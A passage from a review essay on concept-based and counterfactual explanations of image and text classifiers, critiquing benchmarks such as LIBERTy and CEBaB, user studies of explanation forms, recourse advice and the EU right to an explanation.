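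The weak result for Gemini's edits comes partly from the choice of prompt. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the personal statements and say they kept the best one, which fixes the causes of the changed concept but lets its consequences vary. But in their table, a prompt that fixes all other concepts did better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order score of 0.58 against 0.54. It would still have done worse than the best matching method.

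The reference effects have faults too. People who checked the personal statements could find or infer only 85% of the intended concept values, so some of the changes may never have reached the text. The effects also include everything that the changed concept causes. A matching or editing method can therefore score lower because it doesn't account for how the invented causal model assigns nurses to departments. Toker and colleagues argue that this causal model needn't resemble the real world, because faithfulness concerns only the explained model. But a different formula for departments would give gender a different reference effect on the same explained model. Similarly, in the example of GPT-4o and the job applicants, if race affects education or work experience in the causal model, GPT-4o's ratings may have changed because of those. Testing this would require changing only the applicant's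 race and running GPT-4o again.

### What would refute each form of explanation

LIBERTy's scores suit concept attribution. The other forms make different claims, so they need different tests:

| Form | Claim | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Concept attribution | Changing this concept has an effect of about this size | The scores against measured effects |
| Sufficient concept set | The prediction stays while these concepts stay | The prediction under new variations of all the other concepts |
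| Contrastive concept set | Removing these concepts changes the prediction | The prediction with these removed and the others kept |
| Counterfactual concept change | These new values would produce that output | The output for realistic inputs with those values |

Kumar and Ahuja advise avoiding deletion, but claims about removal can't be tested without it. An investigator who says that "harbour" is enough without the sea has to remove the sea. A weighted sum like SURF's can't replace deletion, so deletion's faults are a reason to delete in several ways and check the results.

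One counterexample refutes the claim that a set of concepts is strictly sufficient, whereas an attribution can be roughly right. The most informative variations to test include evidence for rival classes and leave out the concepts that usually accompany the set. For the weaker claim that the prediction holds at least 99% of the time, 299 random variations without a failure would give 95% confidence. To show that the set is also minimal, the investigator has to find a variation for each concept in which that concept is missing and the prediction changes.

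To test a counterfactual explanation, such as the claim that a model would classify a goat as a sheep if it had wool, the investigator has to produce the changed picture and have someone other than its editor check that the right concepts changed. The investigator also tests a version redrawn with the same concepts, to control for the effects of redrawing. Because wool can look many ways, the test needs several woolly versions of the goat. If the model classifies nine out of ten as sheep, the explanation is useful, but if it classifies only one that way, something else in that picture was probably responsible.

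### Testing on the edits that produced the explanation

Suppose a model classifies an image as a pickup only when it contains a cargo bed and either wheels or road. An investigator whose image editor always replaces wheels with road will wrongly conclude that the cargo bed alone is enough. Testing a thousand more images with the same editor would only make the investigator more confident in this false rule, because every image would contain wheels or road.

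New samples protect against chance but not against a fault in the procedure that generates the samples. This circularity problem affects the accuracy figures for UnCLE.

Toker and colleagues find the same problem in CEBaB. Explanations based on a language model's edits had previously done best on that dataset, but on LIBERTy they did worse than matching. Toker and colleagues argue that people and language models both make small changes to the existing text, so CEBaB measures how well a method imitates human editing and not whether it estimates causal effects. This claim is too strong, because if someone rewrites only the sentence about the food, the change in the model's output is a real effect of that edit, and an explanation that predicts it correctly captures something about the model. But if human and language-model edits omit the same consequences of a change, CEBaB can't reveal the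 omission.

LIBERTy has its own circularity, which favours matching methods. The texts these methods retrieve come from the same causal model as the reference texts, and GPT-4o generated both, whereas Gemini's edits come from a different language model. In ordinary use, an investigator may not have such a collection of texts with known concept values.

A test is more convincing the less it shares with the method that produced the explanation. The pickup rule, for example, could be tested with a second editor that fills gaps with grass, or with real photographs of trucks without wheels or road. When Canizales and colleagues tested contrastive sets on edited pictures instead of edited representations, the sets mostly failed as claims about the pictures, although they may still be true of the head. Investigators should therefore decide whether an explanation is a claim about the pictures or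 about the head before choosing a test.

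## What each form of explanation does for its readers

An explanation of a model can be accurate and still be useless to its reader. An applicant refused a loan by a model wants to change or contest the decision. A doctor using a diagnostic model has to decide whether to rely on it for each patient. The developer who trained the model wants to find its errors. All three also need some idea of what the model will do in the next case.

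Going by what each form states, these are the matches one would expect:

| Task | Usual reader | Form that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model on new cases | Professionals, developers | Sufficient concept sets |
| Finding errors | Developers | Contrastive sets and counterfactual changes for wrong outputs |
| Changing an outcome | People subject to a decision | Counterfactual changes to concepts they can influence |
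| Contesting an outcome | People subject to a decision | Counterfactual changes to concepts that shouldn't matter |
| Deciding when to rely on a model | Professionals | Any form, combined with the reader's own knowledge |

Researchers have tested few of these matches. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which only about 7% of papers on counterfactual explanations compared rival methods in tests with users. It adds that many existing user studies had too few participants or used unsuitable statistics.

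### Predicting the model on new cases

Liu and colleagues tested whether UnCLE's rules help people predict an image classifier's labels better than concept scores do. The participants were 18 graduate students with experience in machine learning but no expertise in explaining it. In each of ten tests, a student saw a photograph, the classifier's label and one explanation. The explanation came at random from EAC, an earlier method that scores concepts, or UnCLE's version of Anchors, which gives a sufficient condition. The student then looked at five edited versions of the photograph and said for each whether the classifier would give the same label. Ten more tests used UnCLE's version of LORE, which gives counterfactuals, and the students said whether the classifier would give a *different* label.

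| Question | Explanation | Answered "yes" | "Yes" answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label? | Scores (EAC) | 57.0% | 63.9% |
| Same label? | Sufficient conditions | 60.0% | 72.0% |
| Different label? | Scores (EAC) | 29.3% | 82.8% |
| Different label? | Counterfactuals | 36.1% | 97.0% |

With the rules, the students said "yes" more often and were right more often when they did, so they weren't simply becoming more cautious. If every answer counts equally in these averages, correct "yes" answers rose from 36% to 43% of all answers in the first task and from 24% to 35% in the second.

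A sufficient condition directly answers the question the students faced, whereas a reader of scores has to guess how much of the total the classifier needs. This probably accounts for part of the gain. But the comparison changed both the form of the explanation and the method that produced it. UnCLE's own attribution scores are more faithful than those of earlier methods, so the students might have done better with those scores too. Comparing UnCLE's rules with UnCLE's scores would have been more informative.

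We also need to know how often the classifier kept its label. If it did so for 60% of the edited photographs, a student who always said "yes" would have been right 60% of the time, and the 63.9% for scores would be barely better. With 18 students and no reported significance test, the eight-point difference may also be partly due to luck.

The 97% for counterfactuals comes from a fairly easy test. Suppose the counterfactual is that the label changes when the wheels are removed. Liu and colleagues made the test photographs by editing concepts, so some of them may have lacked those wheels, and the student then only had to notice that they were missing. A professional has to predict the model's label for photographs of other trucks, which is harder. The students' experience with machine learning may also have helped them apply the rules, so the result may not hold for loan applicants or doctors.

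Counterfactuals about ordinary features have had mixed results in helping people predict a system's output. Delaney and colleagues describe two studies with simulated advice apps. In the study of an app that gave advice on drink-driving, people predicted its output on new cases better with counterfactuals than with causal explanations or no explanation. In the study of an app that advised diabetics on insulin, counterfactuals made no difference to people's predictions.

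### How many concepts people can use

Readers can apply a concept explanation to a new image only if they recognise its concepts there. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Three groups saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked each concept as present or absent. A weighted sum of the marked concepts then gave a score for each of four scene classes. A fourth group saw ten example images of each class instead of concepts. Everyone had to say which class the model had chosen.

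| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Model's output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the predicted class was the one that scored highest given the concepts participants had marked. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct concept labels led to the model's actual output, so someone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The shortfall to about 64% therefore came entirely from errors in recognising concepts. The five-point advantage over example images is well within what chance would produce, given about 31 people per group and large differences between individuals.

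The recommended limit of 32 concepts comes mainly from a second part of the study, in which people saw how many of the model's predictions an explanation with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts would get right, and chose the length they wanted. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. This is a limit on what people will accept, and their performance suggests a lower one. Recognition was already worse with 16 concepts than with 8, and the extra concepts didn't improve predictions. However, the first part of the study left out every photograph that the explanation got wrong, so it couldn't show the main benefit of a long explanation, which is that it reproduces more of the model's outputs. A developer may accept 60 concepts to get that benefit.

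These explanations were a kind of attribution, which requires the reader to check every concept on the list. A sufficient set of three concepts requires only three checks, but the reader must recognise all three to apply the rule, whereas a weighted sum can still give the right answer when one concept is missed. If people recognise each concept 72% of the time and their misses are independent, they will recognise all three only 37% of the time, and will often fail to apply a rule that holds. This is a reason to prefer sufficient sets of one or two concepts that are easy to see, even if a longer set applies to more images.

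Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sunnie Kim and others, in which people preferred concept explanations to heat maps and examples because concept explanations resemble human reasoning. That preference seems a poor guide to whether the explanations help, given how little the concepts improved predictions.

### The studies of fault-lines

Akula and colleagues claim that fault-lines, their counterfactual concept changes, suit both experts and laypeople. In the CoCoX user study, people who saw fault-lines predicted the classifier's output better and were more satisfied than those who saw any of nine other kinds of explanation. Delaney and colleagues point out that the study divided 20 experts among ten groups, so the experts' result for CoCoX rests on two people who each saw five test images. The training phase also asked everyone to name a rival class for the model's prediction,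 even though some groups' explanations didn't involve rival classes.

The later study of CX-ToM was larger. Akula and colleagues put 12 non-experts or 5 experts in each of eleven groups. The participants first saw 25 images with the classifier's labels and, in all groups but one, an explanation. They then looked at eight new images without labels or explanations and said what the classifier would output. For one group, CX-ToM also chose the rival class to suit each person. These are the scores for some of the groups:

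| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Heat map (Grad-CAM) | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| Counterfactual image regions (CVE) | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| Fault-lines | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines with a chosen rival class | 72.1% | 74.5% |

If these figures are right, concepts alone and counterfactuals alone help non-experts about equally, and combining them helps considerably more. Choosing the rival class for each person adds only three or four points.

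But the figures have problems. Five experts with eight images each gave 40 answers per group, so a share of correct answers would have to be a multiple of 2.5%, and 74.5% isn't one. One more correct answer moves a person's score by 12.5 points, yet the published standard deviation for that group is 0.7 points. The scores must come from some other calculation. The 21% for people without explanations is also surprisingly low, since they could have named the animal in the picture and hoped the classifier was right. Finally, participants saw only fault-lines that the researchers had cleaned by hand. The study is worth repeating with larger groups and uncleaned fault-lines, because few others compare concept counterfactuals directly with concept scores.

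CVE, one of the rival methods, highlights regions that distinguish one bird species from another. Delaney and colleagues report that it had its own user study, with 26 participants. Accuracy was 77.8% with counterfactual regions, 74.3% with ordinary highlighted regions and 71.1% with no explanation. This is the expected order, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### Close changes and typical ones

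Many methods look for the smallest change that produces a different output, on the assumption that small changes are the easiest to understand. To find out what changes people would make themselves, Delaney and colleagues gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified. The students edited the images, such as a 5 that the network had labelled 3, to help the network label them correctly.

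The students changed much more of the image than three of the four algorithms did. Even the half who were told to make the smallest possible changes altered more than the algorithms. The network's average confidence in the correct label was 0.94 for the students' versions and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the algorithms'. The students had mostly drawn a typical 5, while the algorithms had often altered a few pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

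In a pilot with quick drawings of objects, five people added rotor blades to a helicopter that a network had misclassified as a mushroom. They changed a part that has a name, which fits the idea of explaining by concepts. In both experiments, people also added things more often than they erased them, but a contrastive concept set can't add anything.

The students made large changes, but that doesn't mean people would learn more from them. The students couldn't see how close the network was to changing its label, so drawing an unmistakable 5 was the safe choice. Delaney and colleagues also averaged all the students' versions of a digit before comparing the result with the algorithms' versions, and an average of 42 drawings will usually look more typical than any one of them.

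Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested learning in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*. Their participants played an online game in which they fed leaves from five plants to a pack of aliens. The pack grew with the amount of plant 2, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Nobody told the players this rule. After every second round, they saw a choice that would have given a better result. One group saw the closest better choice, and the other saw a "plausible" one, which had to come from the model's training data. The researchers analyzed data from 74 of the 100 people recruited, excluding those who had rushed or hadn't paid attention.

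Players who saw the closest choices had larger packs in the last two of the twelve rounds than players who saw plausible ones, although Kuhl and colleagues had expected the plausible choices to help more. In the survey afterwards, both groups found the feedback equally useful. When asked which plants mattered, only the group with plausible choices did better than chance, but the difference between the groups was not significant. So the players with the closest choices may have learned what to do next without learning the rule.

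The advantage in pack size may be less reliable than it looks. Each round multiplies the existing pack, so a few players who find a good diet early can raise a whole group's average. The exclusions were also uneven, with 10 people removed from one group and 16 from the other. Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge that in a made-up world, no combination of plants looks more natural to a newcomer than any other. But readers have strong expectations about wheels and roads. The nearest change for a picture can involve removing some road even though road counts in favour of "pickup", and that would probably confuse people more than an odd mixture of alien plants.

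The two studies are compatible. Kuhl's players were learning an unfamiliar rule and could compare a small change with their own last choice, whereas Delaney's students already knew what a 5 looks like. A sensible compromise for images would be to change as few concepts as possible, but to change each one enough for a person to see.

Working with counterfactuals also takes effort. Delaney and colleagues mention a study in which people took longer on tasks that involved counterfactuals, found them harder and made more mistakes. In another study, people were better at predicting an outcome from the input than at finding a change that would alter that outcome. This favours giving readers the change itself rather than a list of scores they have to work it out from.

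### Finding errors

Developers can test any suspicion by running the model again, so they need an explanation only to decide what to test. Good leads include finding that "road" alone is enough for the label "truck", or that a concept change that corrects one mistake also corrects hundreds of others. A false lead wastes about an hour of a developer's time, while an applicant who follows bad advice may lose a year. Developers can therefore use explanations that would be too unreliable for anyone else, including attribution scores, which help them sort through a long vocabulary quickly.

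Most of the evidence that counterfactuals help people find errors comes from demonstrations. In the dermatology audit by DeGrave and colleagues, for instance, no second group searched for errors without the generated images, so we can't tell how much the images helped.

Akula and colleagues ran a small experiment that comes closer to a developer's work. People saw the predictions and explanations of two networks, the older AlexNet and the more accurate ResNet-50, and judged which was more reliable. Both networks had classified all the images correctly, so people could not use the predictions to tell which was better. People who saw CX-ToM's explanations chose ResNet-50 with an average confidence of 7.7 out of 9. The groups with TCAV, CEM and Grad-CAM also chose it, but with a confidence of only 4.9, 4.2 and 2.6, and the remaining groups failed to identify it. Each group had four people, who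 would all be right one time in sixteen if they guessed.

In a much larger study that Delaney and colleagues describe, counterfactuals did not improve people's understanding of a classifier. The 1,150 participants drew objects for it to recognise. Some then saw similar drawings from the same class, such as other avocados, and some saw counterfactuals, which were similar drawings from other classes, such as pears and potatoes. The explanations made a difference only when the classifier had got the drawing wrong, and then only drawings from the same class improved understanding. Delaney and colleagues suspect that seeing up to three rival classes at once confused people. If so, a developer investigating a mistake should compare the wrong label only with the correct one.

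### Changing a decision or contesting it

A counterfactual change is the obvious form of explanation for someone who wants a different decision, but many valid changes are useless as advice. "You would have got the loan if you had been younger" may be true of the model, but the applicant cannot act on it. Useful advice must involve only actionable concepts, those the person can change.

An investigator can build this into the search for a change. They fix the weight at zero for every concept the person can't alter, and allow some others to move in one direction only:

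$$w_i = 0 \ \text{ if concept } i \text{ is fixed}, \qquad w_{\text{age}} \ge 0$$

The cost of a change should then reflect the effort it takes, which may have little to do with distance in the representation space.

Suppose a loan applicant is 6 points short of approval. Each year younger would add half a point, each extra €100 of monthly income would add 1 point, and each €1,000 less borrowed would add 2. She would get the loan if she were 12 years younger, earned €600 more a month or borrowed €3,000 less. She can make only the last change immediately. If raising her income takes a year, she will be a year older by then and will need to earn €650 more a month. The bank may also have retrained its model in the meantime, so advice that takes a year to follow is reliable only if the bank promises to honour it.

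Delaney and colleagues cite a study in which people judged the quality and clarity of counterfactual explanations differently depending on whether a person could change the features involved. The same study found that changeable features are often hard to distinguish from fixed ones. A postcode, for example, is changeable for someone who can afford to move. Any fixed list of actionable concepts will be wrong for some people, so it would be better to let applicants rule out a suggested change and ask for another.

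For images and text, advice should come from edits to the input, because Canizales and colleagues found that changes that worked when made to the model's representation mostly failed when made to the images. A patient who retakes a photograph based on an edit to the representation may well get the same result again.

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know about changes she couldn't make herself, which good advice leaves out. If an applicant would have got the loan had she been younger and otherwise the same, she can't act on that, but she can complain about it. An explanation limited to actionable concepts would include borrowing less but omit the effect of her age. People subject to a decision should therefore be able to get both kinds of explanation, clearly labelled.

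### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Delaney and colleagues cite legal analyses according to which counterfactual explanations comply with the regulation. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, after a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment.

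The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex mathematical formula would not be enough, because it isn't intelligible. The Court also suggested that telling people the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough.

That is close to a definition of a counterfactual change, but the Court neither required counterfactuals nor held that one is always enough. It left the national court to judge whether such information would do in this case. "How far" also suggests more than a single change. A customer who is told that €600 more income would have been enough does not learn whether age or address mattered.

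The words "actually applied" seem to rule out explanations that are true only of a stand-in for the model. That would exclude LORE's rules whenever its decision tree disagrees with the model. The Court also connected this right with people's ability to contest a decision. On that reading, a company can't meet its duty by reporting only changes that the customer could make, because those changes may be the least useful for a complaint.

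### Deciding when to rely on a model

An explanation of an output doesn't establish that the output is right. If a model labelled a picture "ship" and the concept "harbour" alone was enough for that label, a reader who can see that the harbour is empty learns why the model got it wrong. Someone who can't judge the picture learns only what the model relied on. A professional therefore benefits from an explanation to the extent that they can check it against something they know.

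Researchers studying reliance should count separately how often people follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong. If an explanation raises both figures from 70% to 90%, people trust the model more but are no better at recognising its mistakes. Something like this is a real risk, because in the insulin app study that Delaney and colleagues describe, people followed the app's advice even when it was incorrect.

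Many studies measure trust instead, which is easier. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) examines explanations that show what changes would have made a model more or less confident in its output. For example, a model might approve a loan with 60% confidence and would have been 90% confident if the applicant had earned more. In two experiments, these explanations improved people's understanding of the model and their trust in it. Charts of the changes led to more trust and satisfaction than examples did in one of the two domains, but there was no evidence that the charts were easier to understand. The paper does not test whether people also make better decisions, leaving that to later studies.

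An explanation can improve people's understanding of a model while lowering their trust in it. In the CX-ToM study, people who had seen certain heat maps predicted the classifier's outputs slightly better than people who had seen no explanation, but said they trusted it less.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that misleading explanations of an opaque model could manipulate even experts' trust in it. They deliberately constructed the explanations and showed them to experts in the field where the model was meant to be used.

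Sufficient concept sets make it easy to mislead readers without stating anything false. If a lending model approves applicants who have either a high income or the right postcode, a loan officer who sees only the sufficient set "high income" will think the model reasonable. The officer would have to lower the income in the application and run the model again to discover that the postcode would also have been enough.
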